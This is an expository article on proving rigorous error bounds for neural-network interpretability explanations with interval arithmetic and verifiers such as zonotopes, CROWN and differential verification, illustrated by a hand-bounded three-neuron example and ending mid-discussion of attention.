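# Rigorous error bounds for interpretability claims using validated numerics and interval arithmetic

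## What a rigorous error bound on an explanation is

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training produces millions or billions of numerical coefficients but no readable program, so researchers look for an explanation, which is a simpler function that approximates the network on some range of inputs. It can be a small part of the network, a short program or a formula. An explanation seldom matches the network exactly, and researchers usually estimate the error by running both on examples and comparing their outputs.

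A rigorous error bound replaces that measurement with a theorem that, for every input in a given set, tested or not, the explanation's output lies within a given distance of the network's output. The mathematics comes from two fields. Validated numerics, a part of numerical analysis, computes intervals that provably contain the true answer. Neural network verification, a part of computer science, proves properties of networks over whole regions of inputs, for instance that no small change to an image alters its classification. In the last few years, researchers have begun to apply both to explanations, first of toy models and later of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

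### What a network computes

The simplest kind of network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers h, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights W, adds a learned list b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry of the result. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of the layer's output is a neuron, and its value is an activation. A network of ReLU layers is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space is divided into regions and the output follows one linear formula within each. This makes it easier to prove things about the network, although the number of regions can be enormous.

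Most language models are transformers, which have more parts. The model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each position a vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes these vectors as a shared channel, the residual stream, which every component reads from and adds its output to. (The name is unrelated to the residual of an explanation, defined below.) One kind of component, the MLP block, is a small layered network that works on each position separately. The other kind, the attention head, moves information between positions. It uses three learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value from each position's vector. It scores a pair of positions by the dot product of one's query with the other's key, divided by a constant. Softmax then turns the scores for each query, s₁, …, sₙ, into positive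 weights that add up to one, where weight i is exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of all the exp(sⱼ). The head averages the values using these weights and multiplies the result by another matrix to produce its output. The model's final matrix produces a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Most components also have a LayerNorm before them, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation and rescales the result with learned coefficients. Barez and colleagues leave it out of their equations, reasoning that for a fixed input it is close to a linear map with one scalar factor. This simplification doesn't work in a proof that covers many inputs at once, because the factor changes from input to input. Attention poses a similar difficulty because it multiplies quantities that all depend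 on the input, and its softmax also involves exponentials and a division.

### Circuits and patching

The most common form of explanation for a transformer is a circuit. If we draw the network as a graph, with components as nodes and information flow as edges, a circuit is a subgraph that supposedly produces a given behaviour. A much-studied circuit in the smallest version of GPT-2 is for indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a necklace to" with "Mary".

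A circuit cannot run on its own because its components need input from the rest of the network. Researchers supply that input by patching, or ablation, which replaces the activations outside the circuit with zeros, averages over a dataset, or their values on another prompt. The circuit and the patching rule together define a function that researchers can run on test prompts and compare with the full model. In Barez and colleagues' survey, a circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it carries activations from a different, corrupted prompt, and necessary if removing it disrupts the behaviour. According to the survey, a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, and it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

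The patching rule can greatly change how important a set of neurons appears. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked twelve neurons in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, that seemed important for two-option questions about capital cities. Setting all twelve to zero cut the model's margin, the lead of the right answer's logit over the wrong one's, by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed the margin by about 0%. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question (typical size 2.53, typical deviation 0.12), so zeroing them removed a constant that the answer depended on, while swapping their values changed almost nothing. A circuit that omits these neurons therefore looks poor if they are zeroed but excellent if their values are swapped.

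### The residual and its bound

Write f for the network, or the part of it under study, and g for the explanation. The residual is the difference between them on the same input:

r(x) = f(x) − g(x).

A residual bound is a proved statement that |r(x)| ≤ δ for all x in D, where δ is a stated number and the domain D is a stated set of inputs or internal activations. If the outputs are lists of numbers, |r(x)| is a measure of size such as the largest entry. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) states claims about circuits in this form. Its domain is a union of balls around chosen data points, and the outputs of the circuit and the network must stay within δ of each other throughout it.

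An average error over samples does not bound the largest error. Suppose the explanation is g(x) = 0 on the interval from 0 to 1, and the network also outputs zero there, except for a triangular spike of height 1 between 0.499 and 0.501, which a few ReLU neurons can produce. The average error over the interval is 0.001, but the largest is 1. A hundred inputs drawn at random all miss the spike about four times in five, and the measured error is then exactly zero.

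A circuit can match the full model much worse on some inputs than it does on average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compared the circuit for indirect object identification with the full model on a million pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt was to be completed and the other supplied the patched activations. The KL divergence between the two outputs, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more, had a mean of 5.15 and a maximum of 14.64. Many of the worst sentences involved a kiss or a necklace in otherwise ordinary contexts. The study paired prompts more freely than the original dataset did, which may have made the patching harsher. A circuit for a different task, completing a year with a later one, did better, with a mean of 2.09 and a maximum of 5.31. The 14.64 is the maximum only over the pairs tested,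 and the dataset included just eight objects to give, so the true maximum over all sentences of that form could be higher.

Finitely many samples can support a proof if something is known about the function between them. If the residual f − g changes by at most L units of output per unit of input, and every point of the domain lies within a distance τ of some sample, then the residual nowhere exceeds its largest sampled value by more than L·τ. The spike above has slopes of 1,000. Certifying that a function with such slopes stays below 0.1 takes samples every 0.0002, or 5,000 of them, even when every sample is zero. An equally fine grid in ten dimensions has about 10³⁷ points, so work on networks relies on methods that handle whole regions at a time.

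The formula |r(x)| ≤ δ has a meaning only once its author has specified, among other things, the domain of x and the quantity being bounded. A bound over all prompts of ten tokens covers a finite set, though usually one too large to list, whereas a bound over a ball of input vectors covers infinitely many points, most of which correspond to no text. A bound on logits can yield a bound on answers, because if no logit moves by more than δ, the model's top token stays on top wherever its lead exceeds 2δ. The reverse does not hold, because two functions can agree on every top token and still assign it very different probabilities.

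The patching rule is also part of the claim, because it is part of g. Hadad and colleagues distinguish two kinds of guarantee. The first fixes the patched values and lets the input range over a region. The second fixes a finite list of inputs and lets the patched values range over everything the components outside the circuit can produce on a region. A circuit might satisfy either without the other. Finally, the claim depends on the arithmetic. The exact network is a function on real numbers, while the deployed network is what a particular machine computes with rounded numbers in a particular order, so a theorem about the exact network does not automatically apply to the deployed one.

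### Computing with intervals

Interval arithmetic is the basic tool of validated numerics. An interval [a, b] stands for an unknown real number between a and b, inclusive. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower endpoints to the sum of their upper endpoints, so [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7]. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of one endpoint from each. For [−1, 2] × [3, 4], these are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result is [−4, 8]. For a function that never decreases, such as ReLU or the exponential, applying the function to both endpoints gives the new interval, so ReLU sends [−4, 8] to [0, 8].

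These rules have the inclusion property, which means that if x lies in X and y lies in Y, then x + y lies in X + Y, and likewise for the other operations. Since the result of each step encloses every possible value, it can serve as input to the next step, through a formula of any length. Evaluating the formula once with intervals in place of numbers therefore gives an interval that contains every value the formula takes on the input intervals. A network is a long formula made of such steps, so one pass through it can cover infinitely many inputs.

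A computer stores only finitely many numbers, so calculating the ends of an interval can introduce rounding errors. In the usual 64-bit format, 0.1 and 0.2 have no exact representation, and adding them produces a number that prints as 0.30000000000000004. An interval whose ends have such errors may not contain the true value, so it no longer proves a bound, however small the errors are. Outward rounding fixes this by rounding every lower end down to the next machine number and every upper end up. *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof In Analysis* (Rychlik, 2026) includes this rounding in its definition of interval addition. To add 0.1 and 0.2 this way, one first encloses each between the two nearest machine numbers, then adds the lower ends, rounding down, and the upper ends, rounding up. The result runs from about 0.29999999999999993 to about 0.30000000000000004 and contains the real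 number 0.3.

The weights of a network need no such enclosure at the start, because they are already machine numbers and a proof can treat them as exact. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026), a paper on proving the stability of dynamical systems, treats stored parameters this way. The rounding error in a single addition is tiny, but these errors accumulate over the billions of operations in a large network.

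The dependency problem is a worse source of width. Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as a separate variable that can take any value in its interval. For x in [0, 1], x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic returns [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. This interval contains the correct answer but is too wide to be much use. Variables recur throughout a layered network because every neuron in a layer uses the same activations from the layer below.

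Bounding the network and the explanation separately and then subtracting gives a residual bound of at least half the width of the network's output range, however good the explanation is. For example, if f and g are the same function and an interval computation encloses the output of each in [2, 5], the difference of the two enclosures is [−3, 3], although the residual is zero. A proof of a tighter bound has to use the fact that f and g receive the same x and, for a circuit, share most of their weights. Hadad and colleagues join the circuit and the network into one larger network with a common input, so that a verifier that tracks correlations can bound the difference directly. Splitting the domain also helps. On each tenth of [0, 1], interval arithmetic evaluates x − x as [−0.1, 0.1], compared with [−1, 1] on the whole interval.

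### What the method has achieved elsewhere

The mathematician Ramon Moore set out the theory of interval arithmetic in his 1966 book *Interval Analysis*. Hardware support came with IEEE 754, the floating-point standard that nearly all processors follow, which lets a program choose to round up or down. In 2015 the IEEE published IEEE 1788, a standard for interval arithmetic that covers difficult cases, including what a program should return when it divides by an interval that contains zero.

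Mathematicians meanwhile found that they could prove theorems this way. Rychlik traces the practice in analysis to Oscar Lanford, who in 1982 used interval bounds to prove the existence of a function that governs the way many systems become chaotic. Another difficulty, related to the dependency problem, is the wrapping effect. When a system rotates a box, the box no longer lines up with the axes, so the smallest upright box around it is larger, and over many steps the enclosures can grow exponentially. In the late 1980s Gerhard Lohner dealt with this by rotating the coordinates along with the set.

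The best-known result concerns the Lorenz attractor. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three coupled differential equations whose plotted solutions seem to wind forever around a butterfly-shaped object without repeating. The equations magnify small errors, so any computed trajectory soon departs from the true one, and for decades nobody could rule out that the butterfly was a by-product of the computation. *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* (Tucker, 2002) proved that the attractor exists. According to *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), the numerical core of the proof was Euler's method, the simplest scheme for following a differential equation, with interval arithmetic supplying error bounds. Tucker divided the relevant region into small pieces, enclosed the path of each, and subdivided where the enclosures grew too wide. Step-by-step enclosure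 would never finish close to the origin, where a trajectory can linger for an arbitrarily long time, so Tucker used normal form theory there, an analytical change of coordinates. Tucker also showed that the attractor persists under small changes in the equations' coefficients. *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor* (Immler, 2018) later certified the computations with a program that Immler had proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

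Tucker needed mathematical insight where brute-force enclosure failed, and an explanation of a neural network might fill the same role in a proof about that network. Less encouragingly, *Computer-assisted proofs in PDE* (2018), a survey that calls the Lorenz proof the most celebrated in its area, notes that rigorous studies of dynamics had until recently been limited almost entirely to ordinary differential equations, typically in few dimensions. The Lorenz system has three variables, whereas the residual stream of the smallest GPT-2 has 768 for every token.

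### Sound, complete and vacuous

Preciado calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as holding over a domain does hold there. A verifier is complete if it can also prove every true property, given enough time. Preciado's own verifier samples a grid and requires a safety margin of L·τ, as in the calculation above. It is sound but incomplete, because it can reject a candidate that satisfies the condition by less than the margin. A rejection therefore does not mean that the claim is false. Complete methods exist for ReLU networks and properties that linear inequalities can express, but Hadad and colleagues note that in practice verifiers relax the problem for speed, which gives looser enclosures.

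A procedure is sound only if every step preserves inclusion, including the tests that decide when to stop. Outward rounding alone does not guarantee this. Rychlik's paper contains a small proof program meant to show that every starting point in a certain square ends up in a repeating cycle of four points. The program tracks a set of boxes that grows to 9,752 and is empty after seven steps. As printed, it counts a box as captured when its left edge and vertical midpoint are close enough to the cycle, without checking the rest of the box. A wide box could pass this test while part of it lay too far from the cycle, so the conclusion does not follow even though the interval arithmetic is correct.

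A sound method can also return a bound that is true but useless. A bound is vacuous when it rules out only what was already known to be impossible, such as a bound stating that a model's accuracy is at least 0%, or that two probabilities differ by at most 1. Bounds range from vacuous to tight, and where a given bound falls depends on its intended use. Knowing that logits differ by at most 3 is enough to determine the top token where the model's lead is 10, but not where the lead is 2.

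### What a small residual leaves open

A residual bound limits how wrong an explanation g of a network f can be, but not how large or opaque g is. Choosing g = f gives zero residual on any domain, with a one-line proof, but adds no understanding of the network. The size and opacity of g therefore need a separate limit.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers in many different ways, and finds that shorter proofs seem to require and provide more understanding of the mechanism. Proof length is therefore a plausible proxy for insight, at least on the simple task studied. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) considers accuracy alongside other virtues from the philosophy of science, including simplicity, and notes that simplicity can be measured in several ways.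 One can count the entities an explanation posits, the bits needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures may rank the same explanations differently.

A small residual also does not show that an explanation is the only one that fits. Hadad and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Six nodes compute simple functions of two bits, x₁ and x₂, and the output combines all six by XOR, which yields 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The output simplifies to x₂. One node computes x₂ directly, and keeping it alone reproduces the output. Keeping only two other nodes, which compute x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂, also reproduces it. The two circuits share no nodes, and each has a residual of exactly zero on all four possible inputs.

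Many explanations can also fit a trained network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then enumerated its subnetworks. They found 85 that did the task perfectly, each with an average of about 536 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates. They checked agreement on validation samples. A proof over a continuous domain would rule out any candidates that fail between the samples, but the six-node example shows that more than one could remain.

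How much this matters is debatable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that methods for finding circuits can recover structurally different circuits that implement the same computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a harder case, in which two research teams gave inconsistent accounts of how the same model performs the same task. A bound on the final outputs cannot decide between accounts that both predict those outputs. Separating them requires claims about the network's internals, for instance that a certain group of activations stays within δ of a quantity specified in the explanation. Such a claim is also a residual bound, with an intermediate layer in place of f, and it must hold for all activations the earlier layers can produce.

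## A three-neuron network bounded by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere in [−1, 1], and three hidden neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1·ReLU(x₂).

Suppose a researcher proposes the first two neurons as a circuit and patches in zero for the third:

g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The residual is 0.1·ReLU(x₂), which is zero for negative x₂ and rises to 0.1 at x₂ = 1. It therefore lies in [0, 0.1], and the circuit is a good one. For a network this small, we can find the bound by subtracting the formulas. For two networks with thousands of neurons, a verifier has to compute the bound mechanically, and the standard methods differ greatly in how tight their bounds are.

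### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies the interval arithmetic of the previous section one layer at a time, computing one interval for each neuron from the intervals of the layer before.

Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie in [−2, 2], so their ReLUs lie in [0, 2]. The third neuron contributes between 0 and 0.1. Summing these ranges gives IBP bounds of [0, 4.1] for f and [0, 4] for g, so the residual lies in [0 − 4, 4.1 − 0] = [−4, 4.1]. This bound is valid but useless, because it allows the circuit's error to be as large as IBP's upper bound on f.

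Some of the excess comes from inside each network. IBP adds the maximum of x₁ + x₂ to the maximum of x₁ − x₂, both 2, although the first requires x₂ = 1 and the second requires x₂ = −1. The exact ranges are [0, 2.1] for f and [0, 2] for g. Subtracting these exact ranges still gives [−2, 2.1], so no method that bounds the two networks separately can give a tighter bound on f − g here.

IBP's advantage is that it takes little computation. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), describing their verifier in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, say it needs about two operations for each operation of the network, one for each end of the interval. Slower methods often use IBP as their first step.

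### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of where the uncertainty came from. Each quantity is written as a centre plus multiples of error terms ε₁, ε₂, …, which can each take any value in [−1, 1], and different neurons can share error terms. This method is also called affine arithmetic. In the example, x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, so adding x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ gives 2ε₁ because the ε₂ terms cancel. The interval for a quantity is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

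Weighted sums are exact in this format, and so is ReLU when its input has a known sign. A neuron whose input ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u is called unstable, and here the method has to approximate. It replaces ReLU(z) with

λz + μ + μ·ε_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −lu/(2(u − l)).

As ε_new varies, this sweeps out a sloping band just wide enough to contain the graph of ReLU. On [−2, 2] both λ and μ are 1/2. On [−1, 1], the range of the third neuron's input, λ is 1/2 and μ is 1/4. The whole network becomes

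f = 1.025 + ε₁ + 0.05ε₂ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄ + 0.025ε₅,

which lies in [−1.05, 3.1]. The upper end has improved from 4.1 to 3.1. The lower end is worse than IBP's 0, because the band dips below zero where ReLU does not. PyRAT runs intervals alongside zonotopes by default and intersects the two, which would give [0, 3.1].

The bound on the residual depends on whether the circuit's copies of the first two neurons reuse those neurons' error terms, ε₃ and ε₄. If the verifier gives the copies new error terms, ε₆ and ε₇, the residual contains 0.5(ε₃ − ε₆) + 0.5(ε₄ − ε₇), and its range is [−2.05, 2.1]. If the copies reuse ε₃ and ε₄, those terms cancel and the range is [−0.05, 0.1]. Reusing them is valid because each error term stands for an approximation error determined entirely by the neuron's input, and each copy has the same input as the original.

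Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, work through nearly the same example. Their network has the first two neurons above, with inputs in [0, 1], and they compare it with an identical copy. Subtracting separately computed zonotopes bounds the difference between the two networks by [−1, 1], while tracking the difference directly gives [0, 0].

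Every unstable neuron adds an error term to the zonotope that stays in the calculation for all later layers, so the amount of computation grows as the analysis proceeds. According to Lemesle and colleagues, an operation on d neurons with m error terms takes computation at least proportional to m·d. Verifiers limit m by merging error terms, which loses some of the correlations and widens the resulting bounds.

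### Two lines around a ReLU

The band in a zonotope has parallel edges. Linear relaxation allows the two edges to have different slopes. If l ≥ 0 the neuron simply passes its input on, and if u ≤ 0 it outputs zero. For an unstable neuron,

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph of ReLU over [l, u]. According to *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021), it is the best upper relaxation available. No single lower line is best, and much of the method's performance depends on the choice of slope.

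CROWN, also known as DeepPoly, combines these lines by backward substitution, a procedure described in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). It starts at the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line. The result is linear in the neurons' inputs, which are themselves weighted sums of the layer before, so the procedure substitutes those sums and repeats until it reaches a linear function of x₁ and x₂. The maximum of that function over the square is easy to find because it occurs with each input at one end of its interval. A lower bound works the same way with the lines exchanged.

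For f alone, the upper lines are z/2 + 1 for the first two neurons and (x₂ + 1)/2 for the third. They add up to x₁ + 0.05x₂ + 2.05, which is at most 3.1. Lower lines of slope 0 give a lower bound of 0, so f is in [0, 3.1].

Now apply the procedure to a single combined network that computes f − g, the arrangement that Hadad and colleagues use for image classifiers. It has five neurons: the network's three, and the circuit's copies of the first two, which have weight −1. An upper bound on the residual uses upper lines for the network's neurons and lower lines, with slopes α₁ and α₂, for the copies:

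f − g ≤ [(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1] + [(x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1] + 0.05(x₂ + 1) − α₁(x₁ + x₂) − α₂(x₁ − x₂).

With both slopes at 1/2, the terms in x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ cancel, leaving 2 + 0.05(x₂ + 1), which is at most 2.1. Slopes of 1/2 for the first two neurons and 0 for the third give a lower bound of −2. The residual is therefore in [−2, 2.1].

That is about half the width of the IBP result but still far too wide to be useful. The problem is clearest at x₁ = x₂ = 0, where every neuron actually outputs zero. The upper line for the first neuron has height 1 there, while the lower line for its copy has height 0. The relaxation therefore allows the network's neuron to output 1 and the circuit's to output 0 on the same input, even though they are the same neuron. The second neuron adds another 1 in the same way.

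Slopes of 1/2 are a convenient choice for this example and not the standard one. CROWN picks 0 or 1 for each neuron, whichever leaves less area between the two lines. On a symmetric range such as [−2, 2] the two tie. Slope 1 throughout gives [−3.1, 3.1], and slope 0 throughout gives [−3, 3.1]. α-CROWN instead treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient descent. In the example, the upper bound as a function of the slopes is

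2.05 + |1 − α₁ − α₂| + |0.05 − α₁ + α₂|.

The upper bound is smallest at α₁ = 0.525 and α₂ = 0.475, where it equals 2.05, while the lower bound stays at −2. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a true bound, so a poor search for slopes makes the result looser but never false. The best slopes for the upper and lower bounds usually differ, so the verifier Luna optimises each set separately (LeCates and Wu, 2026, *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*).

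No slopes get the upper bound below 2.05, since the relaxation allows exactly that value at x₁ = x₂ = 0. (*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) studies such limits in general.)

One backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, according to Li and colleagues. The full analysis takes more, because the lines for a neuron depend on l and u, and the tightest values for those come from running the same procedure starting at that neuron. For n layers of N neurons each, Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021) count on the order of n²N³ operations in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, whereas running the network takes about nN². The work parallelises well, though. Their program took about 34.5 milliseconds to prove that a 34-layer classifier with a million neurons keeps its answer under small changes to an image.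 Verifiers can also save time by taking l and u from IBP and accepting looser bounds.

α-CROWN repeats the whole analysis at every step of its search. LeCates and Wu ran 20 steps on image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, which took Luna an average of 13 seconds on one GPU, against 25 seconds for the most widely used implementation. Both calculate in ordinary floating point, so their bounds are sound only up to rounding error. Programming mistakes are a separate risk. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, address it by checking IBP and CROWN-style bounds against a formal definition of the network in the proof assistant Lean.

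### Splitting the square

An unstable neuron stops being a problem once the sign of its input is known, because ReLU is then linear. Branch and bound uses this by splitting the domain in two when a bound is too loose, bounding each half separately and taking the worse result. It keeps splitting any piece whose bound is still too loose.

In the example, the natural places to cut are the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0, which are the diagonals of the square. After a cut along the first diagonal, the first neuron and its copy are the same linear function on each side and cancel. Slopes of 1/2 for the remaining pair give [−1, 1.1]. A cut along the other diagonal leaves four triangles:

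| Triangle | First neuron | Second neuron | Circuit's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (x₁ ≥ \|x₂\|) | on | on | 2x₁ |
| Top (x₂ ≥ \|x₁\|) | on | off | x₁ + x₂ |
| Bottom (x₂ ≤ −\|x₁\|) | off | on | x₁ − x₂ |
| Left (x₁ ≤ −\|x₂\|) | off | off | 0 |

In all four triangles, both pairs cancel exactly and only 0.1·ReLU(x₂) remains. The two lines that bound this term, with a lower slope of 0, enclose it in [0, 0.1]. The triangles cover the square, so [0, 0.1] holds everywhere, and the method recovers the true answer without splitting the third neuron.

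Triangles are awkward for backward substitution, however, because its last step takes a maximum or minimum over a box. On the right-hand triangle the circuit's output is 2x₁, which is never negative there. Minimised over the whole square, 2x₁ gives −2. β-CROWN, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, corrects for this with Lagrange multipliers. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are non-negative on the triangle, so subtracting any non-negative multiple of either can only lower the value there. Subtracting each of them once gives

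2x₁ − (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 0.

The minimum of this over the whole square is 0, so 0 is a valid lower bound for 2x₁ on the triangle. The multipliers, called β, were both 1 here. In a large network, the verifier finds the multipliers and the slopes together by gradient steps, and any permitted values of either give a true bound. The multipliers also help the verifier discard pieces that contain no inputs. Splitting all three neurons in the example produces eight sign combinations, but only six occur, since x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ − x₂ < 0 force x₂ to be positive.

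Splitting on neurons makes the method complete for ReLU networks, because no approximation remains once every unstable neuron has a known sign. However, k unstable neurons can require up to 2ᵏ pieces. Some such growth is probably unavoidable. Proving a residual bound for two ReLU networks is coNP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every instance unless P = NP. In practice, a verifier stops as soon as every piece meets the target, and β-CROWN made each piece much faster to bound. Wang and colleagues report speedups of up to three orders of magnitude over branch and bound with linear-programming solvers. The verifier built on it, α,β-CROWN, won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024.

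The alternative is to split the inputs and keep every piece a box. Splitting the example into its four quadrants gives [−0.5, 0.6]. Smaller axis-aligned squares of side s give [−s/2, 0.1 + s/2], which approaches the true range but never reaches it, because some squares always straddle a diagonal. Li and colleagues describe processing tens of thousands of boxes at once on a GPU, which helps a lot with the handful of inputs typical of a control problem. Halving each of n inputs once produces 2^n boxes, which is too many to process when n is in the hundreds.

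### Bounding the difference directly

The splitting only established that two copies of a neuron are equal, which we already know from how the circuit was built. A verifier can use this fact directly if the combined network contains ReLU(x₁ + x₂) only once, feeding the output of f with weight +1 and the output of g with weight −1. When backward substitution reaches a neuron that feeds several places, it adds up the weights. Here they sum to 0, so the neuron drops out before the verifier draws any lines around it. The second neuron drops out in the same way, and one pass with no splitting gives [0, 0.1].

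In a deeper network, this works only up to the first layer that the patching affects. After that, a neuron and its counterpart in the circuit receive slightly different inputs, so a verifier cannot merge them. Suppose the outputs of f and g each pass through one more neuron, ReLU(y − 1). IBP puts the two results in [0, 3.1] and [0, 3], and their difference in [−3, 3.1]. But ReLU never decreases and never moves two numbers further apart, so if the inputs of two ReLUs differ by Δ, their outputs differ by an amount between 0 and Δ. Here the inputs differ by between 0 and 0.1, so the outputs do too.

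This is differential verification, which Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) introduced in *ReluDiff* to check that a compressed network still behaves like the original. It carries a bound on Δ through both networks in lock-step. If the two networks have weights W and W′ and biases b and b′ at some layer, and the second network's activations are h′, the difference after the weighted sum is

Δ_next = WΔ + (W − W′)h′ + (b − b′).

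The first term carries forward the difference accumulated so far, and the others add the difference introduced at this layer. In the example, Δ is zero at the hidden layer, and the output weights are (1, 1, 0.1) for the network and (1, 1, 0) for the circuit, so the formula gives 0.1·ReLU(x₂).

Paulsen and colleagues also tested whether existing verifiers could prove that a network equals itself. They joined two identical copies into one network and asked for a bound on the difference. DeepPoly could not prove it however long it ran, and ReluVal, which splits its inputs, timed out after several hours. ReluDiff needed less than a second. It also proved 745 of 842 properties of compressed networks, while no other verifier they tried proved more than 413. So the bounds themselves have to use the correspondence between the network and the explanation, and putting both into one file isn't enough.

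*NeuroDiff* (2020) later replaced ReluDiff's plain intervals for the differences between neurons with linear expressions, which keep more of the correlations. Teuber, Kern and colleagues used zonotopes for the same purpose in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), and measured median speedups of more than 300 times over α,β-CROWN on pruned networks that classify particle jets.

These studies compare networks with similar weights, and joint bounding may work less well for a circuit. If the circuit leaves out most of the network, W − W′ is large, and joint bounding cannot make the omitted part small. It only stops the retained part from adding its own error.

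Teuber and colleagues found in experiments that joint bounds also do little to help prove that two classifiers always give the same answer, and they explained why. For instance, a bound on the difference might allow the top class's lead to shrink by 0.1. Any sizeable domain contains inputs where the lead is smaller than that, and the bound cannot rule out a change of answer on those inputs. They therefore required agreement only where the original network is confident. A softmax probability of at least p means that the top logit exceeds every other by at least ln(p/(1 − p)). Their verifier proved this weaker property in 327% more cases than α,β-CROWN did.

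The same formula converts a residual bound on logits into a statement about probabilities. If the bound is 1, the explanation and the model agree on the top token whenever its logit in the model leads by more than 2. This holds wherever the model gives its top token a probability of at least 0.89.

### Why transformers are harder to enclose

ReLU is about the easiest nonlinearity for these methods because it has one input and a single split makes it exact. The operations in a transformer have neither property.

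An attention score is a sum of products of query and key entries, and both factors depend on the model's input. For a product xy with x in [lₓ, uₓ] and y in [l_y, u_y], verifiers use planes as bounds instead of lines. These planes, known as McCormick envelopes, consist of two below the product and two above. One of the lower planes is l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓl_y. When both factors range over [−1, 1], the planes at x = y = 0 allow anything from −1 to 1, although the product there is 0. Halving both ranges divides this gap by four but never closes it, so branch and bound can only approach the exact answer, whereas with ReLU it can reach it. A head with 64-dimensional queries and keys adds up 64 such products for every pair of positions.

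Softmax uses exponentials, which verifiers enclose between a tangent below and a chord above. At zero, where the exponential equals 1, the chord has height 1.54 on [−1, 1] and 74 on [−5, 5]. Each exponential also appears in both the numerator and the denominator of softmax, so its variables repeat. With two scores in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic on the usual formula puts the first weight between 0.07 and 3.69, although no weight can exceed 1. Rewriting the weight as 1/(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)) gives the exact range, 0.12 to 0.88.

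Even exact ranges for the individual weights don't capture the constraint that the weights add up to one. If both positions hold the value 10, the head's weighted average is 10 whatever the scores are, but multiplying each weight's interval by 10 and adding the results gives a range of 2.4 to 17.6.

LayerNorm has a similar problem because it divides a vector's entries by a standard deviation computed from those same entries. For example, if a vector has two entries, the first in [1, 2] and the second in [3, 4], the first is always exactly one standard deviation below the mean, so LayerNorm without its learned coefficients always maps it to −1. Interval arithmetic, however, encloses the entry minus the mean in [−1.5, −0.5] and the standard deviation in [0.5, 1.5], which gives [−3, −0.33] for the quotient. On a larger domain, the enclosure of the standard deviation can reach zero, and then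 the quotient has no finite bound. Implementations avoid dividing by zero by adding a small constant to the variance, often 0.00001, but the division can still magnify its input about 316 times.

A verifier can still take a transformer as input. Li and colleagues list matrix products, exponentials, square roots, division and softmax among the operations α,β-CROWN supports. But the bounds get looser, since each operation adds slack and the next one starts from the wider range.

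Joint bounding matters all the more for such operations. If q and k are entries of a query and a key in the network, and q′ and k′ their counterparts in the circuit, the products differ by

qk − q′k′ = (q − q′)k + q′(k − k′).

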